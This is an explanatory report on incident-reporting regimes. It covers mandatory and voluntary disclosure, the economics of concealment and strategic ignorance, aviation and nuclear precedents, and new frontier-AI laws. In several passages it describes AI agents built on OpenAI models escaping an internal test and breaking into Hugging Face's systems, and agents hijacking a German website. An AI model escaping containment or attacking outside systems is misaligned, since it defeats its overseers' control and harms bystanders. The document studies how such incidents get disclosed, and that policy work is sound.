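# Incident reporting for safety-critical technology: mandatory and voluntary disclosure, and the incentive to hide

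## What incident reporting is for, and three ways to hide

Incident reporting is the practice of telling an authority, or another body that collects such reports, about events in which a technology caused harm or came close to it. Airlines, reactor operators, drug makers and hospitals all do it. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) reviews nine safety-critical industries in the United States, from nuclear power and rail to dams and pesticides. It found reporting systems in eight of them, not counting databases kept by independent outsiders. The arrangements vary. The International Atomic Energy Agency runs separate systems for power plants, fuel-cycle facilities and research reactors, while American drug regulators rely on one main system, MedWatch, with different forms for different reporters.

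Incident reporting systems exist because the firm that builds or runs a technology is often the first to learn of a failure and understands it best, but is also the party that others are likely to blame. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), a study that California's governor requested, argued that even perfectly designed safety policies would let some serious harms through, so governments need a way to learn about harm after a product is in use. The gap in knowledge between companies and governments is especially wide for AI. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) argues for compulsory reporting because companies understand the technology and its risks far better than governments do, and may be reluctant to disclose what goes wrong.

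Three American states and the European Union have now extended the practice to advanced AI. California was the first state, with SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which was signed on 29 September 2025 and took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). The final, amended version of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* followed on 27 March 2026 and takes effect on 1 January 2027, the law firm Davis Polk reports. Illinois was third with SB 315, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which its governor signed on 6 July 2026. Most of it also takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini, but the duties to publish a safety framework and hire an auditor start in 2028.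 Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* explains that all three laws cover the same companies. They apply to frontier developers, defined as those that train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, and place heavier duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. The EU's AI Act covers many more companies, including providers, deployers, importers and distributors of AI systems on the European market. An amending regulation that entered into force on 27 July 2026, described by the law firm Cooley, delayed the Act's rules for "high-risk" systems, which were due to apply from 2 August 2026. They now apply from 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and from 2 August 2028 for those inside other products, according to the trade association Leaseurope. This delay concerns high-risk systems; the Act also has rules for general-purpose models. As of December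 2026, California's is the only one of the three state laws in force, and it may change soon. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) includes recommendations for wider incident reporting, though they are not yet law.

### Four purposes that pull apart

One purpose of a report is to alert others who face the same danger. For this purpose, speed matters most and a rough account is enough. On 16 July 2026 Hugging Face, a public platform for AI models and datasets, disclosed that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems. KQED reported that Hugging Face had detected the intrusion and shut it down on its own. Five days later OpenAI announced that the attacker was a group of agents built on its own models, which had escaped from an internal test. For any other company the agents might have reached, a two-line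 warning during those five days would have been more useful than a full analysis in the autumn. Demanding a full analysis immediately can even do harm, because the people who would write it are the people trying to contain the problem. Arnold and Llerena suggest a brief notice first in such cases, and a thorough report once the event is over.

Finding the causes of an incident requires detailed, candid accounts, often from the people who made the mistake. Arnold and Llerena list what outsiders would need to know about the Hugging Face break-in: how hard the test environment was to escape, what instructions and incentives the models had, how long detection took, and whether similar events had happened before. Engineers need those answers to prevent a repetition, but prosecutors would want most of them too, so the threat of blame discourages people from giving them. Wei and Heim give the example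 of a voluntary channel that reports directly to a regulator with the power to fine, which the people with the most to tell will avoid. They found that systems built for both learning and accountability are rare in practice because the two goals call for opposite designs, and they suggest a separate system for each. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the American aviation regulator, has at least eight voluntary programmes for different groups of workers, including pilots, dispatchers, technicians and flight attendants.

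An authority that wants to know how often a type of incident happens, and whether it is getting worse, can accept reports with little detail as long as nearly all incidents are reported and everyone uses the same definitions. Wei and Heim cite a study of collisions between wildlife and commercial aircraft, which estimated that 91% were reported to the FAA. The rate may be so high partly because nobody is much to blame for these collisions. Most reports came through one central system, but at least ten others contributed. Air traffic staff alone supplied 7% of the reports, and added detail to another 7% that duplicated reports from elsewhere. To keep the count accurate, someone has to notice when two reports describe the same collision. Anonymity encourages candour but makes duplicates harder to spot. Counts also mislead if an authority punishes firms for high ones, since a firm that starts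 looking harder will report more incidents even if its product is getting safer.

The remaining purpose is to hold someone responsible, which requires a named firm, dates, and evidence that will stand up in court. Illinois uses the same reports for every purpose. Developers there must send them both to the state's emergency management agency and to the Attorney General, who is the only official able to sue for penalties under the Act. The reports are also to be used in a yearly public summary with the names removed. Developers will presumably be less frank about an incident because the Attorney General receives the report. Accountability still matters, because a system without consequences offers little to the people who were hurt and gives a careless firm little reason to change. But a designer who relies on the same report for both candour and punishment should expect to get less of each.

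### The terms

An **incident** is an event in which a technology caused harm, or in which a safeguard failed in a way that could have caused harm. A **near miss** is an incident in which harm was possible but did not occur. Wei and Heim also separate incidents from hazards, the underlying conditions that make incidents possible. Suppose an infusion pump, which feeds drugs into a patient's vein, has a software fault that can double the dose. The fault is a hazard. If the pump doubles a dose and a nurse stops it in time, that is a near miss. If the patient receives the double dose and falls ill, that is an incident that caused harm.

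Near misses are valuable because they can reveal the same fault as a disaster without the casualties. They can easily go unreported, since no victim comes forward, and lawmakers do not always require reports of them. According to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, amendments to SB 53 narrowed some categories of reportable event to those that result in harm.

**Mandatory reporting** is a legal duty to tell an authority about defined incidents within a set time. The legal definition of those incidents is the **trigger**. **Voluntary reporting** is a channel that people or firms may use without obligation, usually with some protection for the reporter. One law can contain both. Illinois requires frontier developers to report critical safety incidents (the category that all three state laws use) if they involve the developers' frontier models, but only encourages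 reporting if they involve the developers' less powerful models.

Both kinds of reporting concern what a firm already knows. A **search obligation** is a duty to find out more by testing, monitoring or investigating. A **process-control requirement** also sets the method, sampling and frequency of the search, what the firm records, and how long it keeps the results. For the pump maker, "report any overdose you learn of" is mandatory reporting. "Test pumps that hospitals send back" is a search obligation, which the firm could meet by testing two clean pumps a year. "Each month, draw fifty returned pumps at random, test them by this procedure and keep the raw readings for ten years" is a process-control requirement.

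### Three ways to hide

*Knowing and not reporting* is the simplest form of concealment. The pump maker has six complaints of doubled doses on file, its lawyers agree that they meet the trigger for reporting, and nobody sends the report. This is risky because several people have read the files, and an inspector may find them or an employee may talk.

*Not recording or not classifying* means that the firm learns of an event but never records it as reportable. For example, a service engineer might report a problem by phone instead of in writing, a clerk might code an overdose as "user error", or an internal inquiry might stop just before reaching a conclusion. Nobody has to lie outright, and each step may look like ordinary carelessness.

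A firm's room to conceal an incident by how it labels it depends on what triggers a report, and the Hugging Face break-in shows how much room an AI developer may have. OpenAI published its own account of the break-in, so it did not conceal the event. But a California official told a legislative hearing in August 2026 that the break-in "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53, according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local. Arnold and Llerena were less certain. In the three state laws, they found one category of reportable event that might apply, but it had several conditions, and they were unsure whether each was met. Whether the models had deceived their developer, for instance, was hard to judge without the kind of information a report is supposed to supply. A less forthcoming company would have had a respectable legal argument for not disclosing the break-in.

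*Not looking* leaves the firm with nothing to record. The pump maker never tests returned pumps, or tests only new ones, and so never learns that old ones double the dose. This is called **strategic ignorance** when a firm chooses it because knowing would create a duty or a liability. Ignorance can also be innocent, since a small manufacturer may lack the money for a test or may not have thought of it, and the two kinds look alike from outside. Arnold and Llerena describe how a law can produce the strategic kind in AI. If a company must report only what comes up in a risk assessment, and the law sets no minimum standard for the assessment, the company does better by assessing less rigorously or not at all.

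To tell these apart after the fact, an investigator must find out what the firm knew and when, which is often the hardest information to get. OpenAI let researchers from two nonprofits, METR and Redwood Research, examine the break-in, but Mission Local reports that they agreed not to assess how well the company had investigated and responded. Their window ran from 26 June to 13 July, although OpenAI acknowledged it had detected irregular activity in May. Their findings cannot show whether the company failed to understand the early signs or understood them and carried on.

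### What a bare duty to report can reach

Suppose a law requires firms to report every incident they know of or pay a fine. To enforce it, an authority must show that an incident happened and that the firm knew. If a firm knew and kept quiet, its complaint files may prove both. If it avoided writing things down, the authority has to rely on people's memories and argue about how incidents were labeled. If it never looked for incidents, it has not broken the law, because the law covers only incidents the firm knows of.

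Careful drafting can extend the duty to report a little. In New York and Illinois, the reporting period starts once a developer has learned enough facts to support a reasonable belief that an incident occurred, so a company that has those facts cannot avoid reporting by declining to draw the conclusion. But a duty based on reasonable belief applies only once the company has the facts, and it does not make the company run tests that could reveal them.

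The duty may also make things worse by discouraging firms from looking for faults. Before it existed, the pump maker could test its returned pumps, find the fault and quietly fix it. Now it must report the fault, and may then face an inspection and a lawsuit. The test is as useful for engineering as before, but these added risks may lead a firm that was undecided about testing to decide against it. A larger fine for failing to report does not solve this on its own, because it also gives firms that don't yet know of a fault more reason to avoid finding one. Whether many firms respond like this depends on the consequences they expect if they test and if they don't.

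Several things weaken the incentive to hide. A firm needs to find faults to sell something that works, and injured customers may sue it regardless of what it knew. Outsiders may also learn of an incident before the firm reports it. Mission Local notes that Reuters linked OpenAI to an earlier incident that the company had not disclosed, in which agents hijacked a German website in May 2026. California accepts reports from the public as well as from developers, through a portal provided by Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*.

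This outside pressure is strong where harm is quick and visible, as in a plane crash. It is much weaker where harm is slow or spread thinly over many people, or where the failure happens on the firm's own premises. Many failures of advanced AI are of the last kind. Arnold and Llerena point out that developers will often use their most capable models internally before anyone else has them, and may run them with fewer safeguards. The agents that attacked Hugging Face left OpenAI's systems and reached a company that was monitoring its own. If they had stayed inside OpenAI's systems, the public would have depended on OpenAI to notice the problem and disclose it.

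## Working out what a firm gains by hiding or not looking

Economists have modelled what a firm can expect to pay if it looks for faults and if it doesn't. The pump maker discussed earlier can serve as an example, using invented amounts in units that could be $10,000 or $1 million. There is a 0.2 chance that its pumps have the defect that doubles doses. If they do, there is a 0.1 chance that outsiders, such as a hospital or an inspector, will find it, and the firm then pays 100 in all, including the repair. A proper search costs 1 and always finds the defect if it is there. Repairing the defect before outsiders notice costs 10.

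### When the firm already knows

Kaplow and Shavell (1994), in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior*, asked when people who have broken a rule will admit it. Suppose an authority catches a violator with probability p and then imposes a penalty s, but imposes only r on violators who report themselves. A violator who stays silent faces an average penalty of p × s. One who cares only about the average penalty will therefore report if r ≤ p × s. With a 0.1 chance of a penalty of 100, the average penalty for silence is 10, so the violator reports if the penalty for reporting is 10 or less.

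Cutting a penalty from 100 to 10 is a form of leniency, meaning a reduced or waived penalty for those who report their own violation or incident. Deterrence stays the same, because a firm deciding whether to break the rule used to expect an average penalty of 10 and now expects a certain penalty of 10. If the authority sets the reduced penalty below 10, firms still report, but they are less deterred from breaking the rule than before. If it sets the penalty above 10, they keep quiet, although firms that dislike risk would pay slightly more than 10 to avoid the chance of paying 100.

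The authority gains because it has fewer firms to inspect. Suppose it inspects a tenth of 1,000 firms, of which 200 have broken the rule. Without self-reporting, it makes 100 inspections. If the 200 come forward, it can make 80 inspections among the other 800, and each firm that stays silent still faces a one-in-ten chance of inspection. But the authority must also process cases it would otherwise have missed. By Kaplow and Shavell's formula, self-reporting at this inspection rate saves money only if an inspection costs more than nine times as much as processing a report. This is a reason not to demand reports of trivial incidents.

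Violators may also spend money on staying hidden. Innes (2001), in *Violator Avoidance Activities and Self-Reporting in Optimal Law Enforcement*, pointed out that violators who report themselves avoid this expense, and that the government can then sometimes deter violations with less enforcement. Suppose a firm can halve its chance of discovery, from 0.1 to 0.05, by spending 3 on lawyers and on keeping awkward facts out of its files. Its average cost of staying silent, including the 3, falls from 10 to 8. The 3 is wasted from society's point of view, and the firm will not report if the authority still charges 10 for reporting.

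Some firms are harder to catch than others. Innes (2000), in *Self-Reporting in Optimal Law Enforcement When Violators Have Heterogeneous Probabilities of Apprehension*, found that the best scheme in that case draws reports only from violators with a high enough risk of discovery. If reporting costs 10, a firm with a 2% chance of having to pay 100 will stay silent. An authority should therefore expect the reports it receives to over-represent incidents that would probably have come out anyway.

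If the pump maker reports a defect, it must also pay for the repair. A known defect costs 10 on average to hide and 10 to repair, so even a small fine for reporting makes hiding less expensive. Suppose the law doubles the cost of getting caught, to 200, for a firm that knowingly hid a defect. Hiding then costs 20 on average, and the authority can charge up to 10 for a reported defect and still receive the report. Harsh penalties for concealment therefore work well on a firm that already knows of its defect. But Kaplow and Shavell also noted that some violators don't know what they have done, such as a firm unaware that a chemical it uses is on the list of regulated toxic substances.

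### When the firm chooses whether to look

*Environmental Self-Auditing* (Pfaff and Sanchirico, 2000) adds to the model the firm's earlier decision about whether to investigate. The firm can repair a problem only if it has investigated. Investigating can be expensive. The paper cites Occidental Petroleum's estimate that it had to monitor 140,000 points for leaks at four Texas plants.

Investigating also leaves test results, memos and employees who know about the problem, all of which help a regulator find anything the firm has not fixed. During a costly environmental review of its brewery in Golden, Colorado, the Coors Brewing Company discovered that spilled beer was causing illegal emissions of ethanol. The state then sought more than $1 million in fines based on the company's disclosure. Pfaff and Sanchirico write that the state would never have known of the violations otherwise.

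The pump maker's options look like this before it knows whether its pumps are defective:

| What the firm does | Calculation | Average cost |
|---|---|---|
| Does not look | 0.2 × 0.1 × 100 | 2 |
| Looks, and reports any defect under full leniency | 1 + 0.2 × 10 | 3 |
| Looks, and reports any defect with a fine of 30 | 1 + 0.2 × (10 + 30) | 9 |
| Looks, hides any defect, and pays double if caught | 1 + 0.2 × 0.1 × 200 | 5 |

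Not looking costs the firm least, even when the authority waives the fine for every defect the firm reports. Outsiders find so few defects that one the firm hasn't found costs it 10 on average, the same as the repair. Looking therefore saves nothing to offset the cost of the search. To make looking worthwhile through leniency alone, the authority would have to waive the fine and also pay the firm more than 5 for each defect it reported.

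Doubling the penalty for concealment makes things worse here, because it raises the cost of looking and then hiding from 3 to 5, while a firm that never looked has concealed nothing and still expects to pay 2. But strategic ignorance does not depend on a special penalty. If the records of a search double the chance that outsiders find the defect, from 0.1 to 0.2, looking and then hiding also costs 5.

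Leniency can still matter a good deal where outsiders are more observant. Suppose they find one defect in five whether or not the firm has looked, so that not looking now costs the firm 4. With no duty to report, the firm would look, because looking and quietly repairing costs only 3. If the law then requires a report and imposes a fine of 30 for each reported defect, looking costs a law-abiding firm 9, so it stops looking. If the authority waives the fine, the cost of looking falls back to 3. Leniency can therefore remove a disincentive that the reporting duty created, but it cannot give firms a reason to look where outsiders rarely find anything.

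### A laboratory test

Researchers studying real leniency programmes cannot vary the rules at will, so Murphy and Stranlund (2005), in *An Investigation of Voluntary Discovery and Disclosure of Environmental Violations*, tested the theory on 180 students at the University of Massachusetts. Each student chose the probability of an accident, from 5% to 95%, and earned less for choosing a safer setting. Students faced a 60% chance of an audit and a $2.50 fine if it revealed an accident, so the average penalty for an accident was $1.50. All the students played this version first, then six others in which they could disclose an accident for a smaller but certain fine. In three of these they learned for free whether an accident had happened, and in the other three they had to pay 20 cents to find out.

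When knowledge was free and the fine for disclosure was $1.50, the expected number of accidents among the 180 students hardly changed, from 91.7 to 91.2, as Kaplow and Shavell's model predicts. The expected number of audits needed fell from 108 to 82. When students had to pay for knowledge, Murphy and Stranlund lowered the fine to 97 cents, the level at which finding out and disclosing is, in theory, just worthwhile. Expected accidents then rose to 98.5, a difference on the edge of statistical significance (p = 0.05). A lower fine compensates people for the cost of finding out, but it also makes accidents cheaper, so they take less care.

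The students followed their financial interest less closely than the models assume. Some disclosed accidents even when the fine for doing so was $2.35, well above the average penalty for silence, and others stayed silent when disclosing was clearly cheaper. The setting also favored disclosure more than real life does. Students had to commit to disclosing before they learned whether an accident had happened, so none of them had to decide whether to report an accident they already knew about. They also faced a 60% chance of an audit, which few firms do. The experiment is better evidence for the direction of the effect than for its size, but it suggests that lowering fines to encourage searches will make firms somewhat less careful.

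### Making ignorance cost more

The obvious alternative is to make not looking more expensive. Pfaff and Sanchirico showed that ordinary liability does this badly, because no single penalty suits both firms that have looked for defects and firms that have not. Suppose that an unrepaired defect does 20 of harm, and that a search raises the chance of outside discovery from 0.1 to 0.2. A penalty of 100 is right for a firm that has looked, because it expects to pay 0.2 × 100 = 20, the same as the harm. A firm that has not looked expects to pay only 10 for the same defect. Raising the penalty to 200 corrects this, but a firm that has looked then expects to pay 40 and would spend up to 40 to repair a defect that does 20 of harm.

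Pfaff and Sanchirico's benchmark solution bases the penalty on investigative effort. In this example, a firm that looked pays 100 and one that did not pays 200. Not looking then costs 0.2 × 0.1 × 200 = 4, while looking and repairing costs 3, so the firm looks. This reverses the usual instinct, which is to punish a firm more heavily if it knew. But the regulator has to observe whether the firm investigated, and Pfaff and Sanchirico thought that it usually could not, so they proposed three substitutes that rely on things it can observe.

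The simplest substitute bases the penalty on disclosure. The authority charges the firm 200 for any defect that outsiders find and the firm has not disclosed, and 20 for a defect that the firm discloses but leaves unrepaired. The charge of 200 applies whether or not the firm knew about the defect, so nobody has to prove what it knew. But the authority must be able to trust the disclosures. A firm might admit to small problems to draw attention away from a large one, or invent a moderate problem without having searched at all.

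The regulator could instead use how it caught the firm to infer whether the firm had investigated. If it finds an internal document describing the defect, the firm probably investigated, so the penalty should be lower. In Pfaff and Sanchirico's example, a firm that investigated has a 30% chance of getting caught, and 70% of such cases involve a revealing document. For a firm that did not investigate, the figures are 15% and 20%. Charging eight times the harm when there is no document, and four-thirds of the harm when there is one, makes the average penalty equal to the harm for both firms. (The article's text says "one-third", but its sums work only with four-thirds.) To set such penalties, the regulator needs reliable statistics on how investigating changes the way firms get caught. It would also have to defend the odd-looking policy of giving lower penalties to firms with incriminating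 files.

Their last proposal, "inverse negligence", adds a penalty when the regulator finds a defect that the firm would have repaired had it known. In the original example, where discovery has a 0.1 chance and costs 100, the extra penalty would have to exceed 50 to make the pump maker look. The regulator must know what the repair would have cost and how much harm the defect does, since those determine whether an informed firm would have made the repair. A regulator may be able to work this out for a pump valve, but it is much harder for a new technology whose faults nobody yet knows how to fix.

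A search obligation is more direct. If an inspector checks half the time whether the firm has searched, the penalty for not searching only needs to exceed 2, because not looking then costs more than 2 + 0.5 × 2 = 3. The penalty can be this small because the inspector has a 50% chance of catching a firm that didn't search, while outsiders catch an ignorant firm only when there is a defect and they find it, which happens 2% of the time.

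A firm can, however, search badly on purpose. Suppose a token search costs 0.2 and catches one defect in ten. The firm pays 0.2 for the search and, on average, 0.2 to repair the defects it finds and 1.8 for those it misses and outsiders discover. The total is 2.2, against 3 for a proper search. If the law only requires the firm to "test its pumps", the token search complies, and a larger penalty for not searching won't deter it. If the rule defines a proper search precisely enough for an inspector to recognise a token search half the time, a penalty of just over 1.6 for token searches is enough to deter them.

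Regulators often lack the knowledge to write such a definition. Polinsky and Shavell (2010), in *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks*, give the example of American bicycle rules, under which makers must test brakes for a 150-pound rider but need not test them for a heavier one or test how long the brake cables last. Mattress makers must test whether a mattress resists a flame for 30 minutes, but need not test whether its smoke is toxic. A firm could therefore comply with these rules without learning anything about the danger it had reason to suspect.

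### Whether silence gives the firm away

Disclosure rules may be unnecessary, because buyers will assume the worst of a firm that says nothing. *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) illustrates this with boxes of apples. A seller knows how many apples are in a closed box and cannot lie, but may say as little as it likes. If it says "at least six", buyers conclude that there are exactly six, since a seller with seven would have said seven. If it says nothing, they conclude that the box is empty, so any seller with at least one apple does better by speaking. Paul Milgrom reached the same result that year. Others call it unravelling, because the sellers with the most apples leave the silent group first, followed by those with the next most. If the argument held for safety, a law requiring disclosure would add little to a law against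 lying.

The argument holds only if buyers know that the seller has the information. Polinsky and Shavell showed what happens when some firms have not looked. Suppose 100 firms make pumps, each with a one-in-five chance of a defect, and 50 of them test. Forty get good results and announce them, while ten find the defect and say nothing. Buyers now face 60 silent firms. Ten of these know they have the defect, and about ten of the 50 that chose not to test have it too, so a silent firm has a one-in-three chance of selling defective pumps. This hurts the untested firms, whose real risk is one in five. It greatly helps the ten that know, because buyers can't tell them apart from the untested firms and so treat a certain defect as a one-in-three risk.

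A firm that has not tested its product would like to prove that it does not know the risks, rather than that it is hiding them, but Polinsky and Shavell doubt that a private auditor could certify this. An authority that can compel testimony under oath has a better chance of establishing it.

Buyers may also be too trusting. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, tested this in a laboratory game in which a sender could disclose or withhold information and a receiver had to act on whatever was disclosed. Senders disclosed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information. Many receivers were not suspicious enough of silence unless they got repeated feedback. Senders who withheld information had, on average, accurate beliefs about how receivers would react. Buyers of safety-critical products tend to lack feedback, because serious failures are rare and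 a hospital may use a pump for years without learning what its maker left out.

Two theoretical papers suggest that a firm can gain by hiding a risk even if only some of its customers fail to suspect it. Li, Peitz and Zhao (2014), in *Information Disclosure and Consumer Awareness*, found that a firm is less likely to disclose a harmful side effect when more of its customers are unaware that there could be one. *Products Liability, Signaling and Disclosure* reports that even a small share of buyers who always assume a product is safe weakens the incentive to disclose.

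Mandatory disclosure can force out bad news when silence does not give firms away, but Polinsky and Shavell found that it also makes information less valuable to the firms that might gather it. When disclosure is voluntary, a firm that tests can publish good news and hide bad news, while a firm that does not test is suspected, like every silent firm, of hiding something. Mandatory disclosure removes both reasons for testing. Firms must publish bad news, and buyers assume that a silent firm has not tested, so in the pump example they put the risk at one in five instead of one in three. Fewer firms test as a result. In the model, voluntary disclosure can leave society better off if the extra good news that firms discover and publish outweighs the bad news they hide. Polinsky and Shavell could find no simple condition for when this happens.

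Their model leans against mandatory disclosure because it gives no value to warning other firms, a benefit that matters for incident reporting. To keep the mathematics manageable, they assumed that every firm makes a different product, so one firm's discovery tells the others nothing. They also state that if the government could perfectly control how firms gather information, it should make disclosure mandatory, since firms could no longer respond by looking less. The case for a mandatory rule therefore depends partly on how well a government can require firms to gather information.

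The result also depends on liability. If a firm must compensate victims only when it was careless, the conclusions stay the same. Under strict liability, the firm pays for all harm however careful it was, so buyers expect full compensation and no longer care whether disclosure is mandatory. A strictly liable firm may even want to publish bad news if customers can use it to protect themselves. For example, a pump maker that has to pay for every overdose would want nurses to know to check the dose.

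### What the models leave out

These models treat a firm as a single decision-maker comparing average costs, but in practice an individual manager decides whether to order the test. If outsiders take five years to find a defect and the manager expects to leave in two, the penalty of 100 will fall on a successor, while a search that finds the defect will cause trouble this year. Angelucci and Han model employers and employees separately. They conclude that an authority should partly reduce the penalty for an employer who reports an employee's misconduct, but punish the employee in full. Existing schemes in the United States and Europe often protect the employees as well. Full punishment makes sense for deterring wrongdoing, but it would be a poor rule for finding the causes of an accident.

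The examples also ignore reputation. Stafford (2008), in *Self-Policing in a Targeted Enforcement Regime*, noted that earlier models had overlooked how reporting its own violations might change a regulator's future treatment of a firm. A report might earn trust or draw more inspections, and either could change the pump maker's decision. If each report costs it 5 in lost sales and extra scrutiny, looking and reporting under full leniency costs 4 instead of 3. If each report earns goodwill worth more than 5, the cost falls below 2 and the firm will look without further inducement.

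The most serious omission is harm to people who never deal with the firm. The pump maker's 100 is only what the firm itself pays, so it excludes harm to patients who never trace their illness to a pump. Disclosure to buyers does little for people who aren't customers, because they can't respond by refusing to buy. Hugging Face was a bystander to the test in which OpenAI's agents broke into it, and no fall in the price of an OpenAI product would have compensated it.

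Larger penalties can make the firm take such harm into account, but only up to what it can pay. Kaplow and Shavell cap the penalty in their model at a level that may represent the violator's wealth, whereas Pfaff and Sanchirico assume for simplicity that no cap limits the penalty. If the pump maker is worth 120, not looking costs it at most 0.2 × 0.1 × 120 = 2.4 on average, however large the fine, which is less than the 3 it would pay to look and repair. A small penalty for failing to search properly would still work on this firm, because an inspector can impose it before anyone has been hurt and while the firm can still pay.

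## Choosing between mandatory and voluntary reporting

A legal duty to report suits events that lawmakers can define in advance and inspectors can later prove. It works poorly for an error like a pilot misreading a chart and noticing in time, because there is no wreckage, the pilot may be the only witness, and no statute could list every way of misreading a chart. Aviation, nuclear power and American railways therefore run voluntary channels alongside their mandatory ones, and anyone designing a reporting regime has to decide which events each channel should cover.

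### What each channel collects

American aircraft operators must immediately notify the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal accident investigator, of any accident and of certain serious incidents, such as an in-flight fire or a flight control failure. The list is the same for every operator, and crashes are hard to hide, so analysts can compare accidents per flight hour from year to year. But a mandatory scheme misses incidents that aren't on its list, and it gives firms little reason to report more than the form requires.

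Voluntary schemes collect near misses and explanations from people who choose to report them, so their counts don't measure how often incidents happen. Suppose 100 nurses at each of two hospitals catch an infusion pump doubling a dose, and 40 report it at the first hospital but four at the second. The pumps are equally bad, but the first hospital looks ten times as dangerous. If it then makes its form easier to fill in, it will look even worse. At best, a voluntary count sets a minimum, because 40 reports of separate events mean that at least 40 happened.

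"Voluntary" reporting also covers two different acts. In aviation, it usually means a worker telling a neutral body about a mistake, often their own, in return for some protection. In AI, it has mostly meant a company publishing an account of its own product's behaviour. The worker risks losing a licence, while the company risks lawsuits and damage to its reputation and sales, so success with one kind of reporting is weak evidence about the other.

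### How the Aviation Safety Reporting System works

On 1 December 1974 a TWA airliner approaching Washington's Dulles airport descended too early and hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people aboard. Its crew had misunderstood what the controller's clearance allowed. Six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake in the same place and narrowly missed the ground. United learned of the error through its internal reporting programme and warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's pilots.

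The FAA responded in 1975 with a national reporting programme. Pilots were reluctant to admit mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences, so in 1976 NASA took over the collection of reports under an agreement with the FAA. NASA understands aviation but has no power to license or fine people who work in it. NASA runs the resulting Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS), and the FAA pays for most of it.

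Pilots, air traffic controllers, dispatchers, flight attendants, mechanics and ground staff can all file reports with NASA. The form has an identification strip for the reporter's name and contact details, and a longer part for what happened and why. At least two analysts, who are experienced pilots, controllers or mechanics, read each report. If it describes a continuing hazard, such as a confusing runway sign, NASA can alert the FAA or the airport without identifying the reporter. An analyst may call the reporter to ask questions, which is possible only because the report is confidential rather than anonymous.

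NASA then date-stamps the strip and returns it. NASA also removes names from the report, and deletes or generalises dates, times and other details that could identify the reporter. It keeps no record of who the reporter was, so it has none to hand over if someone asks later.

Under federal regulations, the FAA may not use the report itself to punish the reporter. If the FAA learns of the violation in some other way, it can still record the violation, but it waives the fine or suspension if the violation was inadvertent and did not involve a crime, an accident or a lack of competence. The FAA must also not have found the person in violation during the previous five years, and the person must use the stamped strip to prove that they sent NASA a report within ten days of the violation, or of when they became aware of it or should have.

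The scheme does not cover accidents or crimes. NASA passes reports of crimes to the Justice Department and the FAA, and reports of accidents to the NTSB and the FAA, with names attached. These exclusions stop people from using a confidential report to avoid an investigation that the public would expect.

The waiver skews reports toward mistakes that someone else may have noticed. A pilot who strays from an assigned altitude and suspects that a controller noticed has a strong reason to file a report that evening, while one who made the same mistake unseen gains only the satisfaction of helping others. Innes's model, in which violators differ in their chances of discovery, predicts this skew.

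NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) received an average of about 400 reports a month in its early years. It has recently received around 100,000 a year, and more than two million since 1976. The annual number rose roughly twentyfold over decades in which airline flying became much safer. Part of the growth comes from airlines' own reporting programmes, which forward reports to NASA electronically. Analysts fully process only a minority of the reports, so a designer who copies the ASRS needs to budget for people to read reports as well as for a form to collect them.

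### One European law, two nuclear channels

The European Union covers both mandatory and voluntary reporting in aviation under one law, Regulation 376/2014, which has applied since November 2015. Pilots, controllers, mechanics and others must report listed occurrences within 72 hours of becoming aware of them, and their employers then have 72 hours to tell the national authority. Anyone may also report an occurrence that is not on the list or that they had no duty to report. Both kinds of report are stored in a common format in national databases and a central European one.

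Unlike the ASRS, the European law protects people who are required to report. Subject to national criminal law, states must not bring proceedings over unpremeditated or inadvertent violations that they learn of only because someone reported them. Employers may not penalise staff on the basis of a report either. The protection does not cover wilful misconduct, or severe disregard of an obvious risk combined with a profound failure of professional care. Lawyers and regulators call this approach a "just culture". It shows that a regime can require reports and still protect the people who make them. However, workers have to trust their employer, who usually sees the report first, whereas in the American system the report can go straight to NASA.

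US nuclear plant operators report incidents to two organisations. They must telephone the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) within one, four or eight hours of specified events, depending on severity, and send a written report on a defined set of events within 60 days. The written reports are generally public. Operators also share experience through the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which the industry set up in 1979 after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. INPO collects accounts of equipment failures and mistakes, including many too minor for the NRC's list, and circulates the lessons to every plant. About every two years, an INPO team that includes staff from other companies examines each plant and reports its findings in confidence to the operator's management.

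In September 1977, a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio, and operators misread their instruments and cut back the emergency cooling water. The reactor was at low power and was not damaged. An engineer at the firm that had designed the reactors at both Davis-Besse and Three Mile Island urged the firm to send out clearer instructions. No adequate warning reached the operators at Three Mile Island, who made the same mistake in March 1979. The NRC had learned of the Davis-Besse event through a mandatory report, but nobody was responsible for making sure that other plants understood it.

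INPO has advantages that the designer of another reporting system cannot simply copy. Every American nuclear operator belongs to it, and each knows that an accident at one plant could close the others. Its ratings affect what plants pay for insurance. It also works beside a regulator that can shut a plant down, so a company that ignores its peers risks harsher action from the regulator. Taking part is legally voluntary, but these conditions put operators under pressure to do so.

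### Whether voluntary reports make anything safer

Collecting many reports does not prove that anyone acted on them. After a Boeing 737 MAX crashed in Indonesia in October 2018, several American pilots used the ASRS to describe trouble with the aircraft or to complain that its manuals explained too little. A second MAX crashed in Ethiopia the following March, killing 157 people. Some of the reports concerned a different fault from the one that caused the crashes, so they were not clear warnings. The complaints about the manuals were relevant, but they did not get the aircraft grounded.

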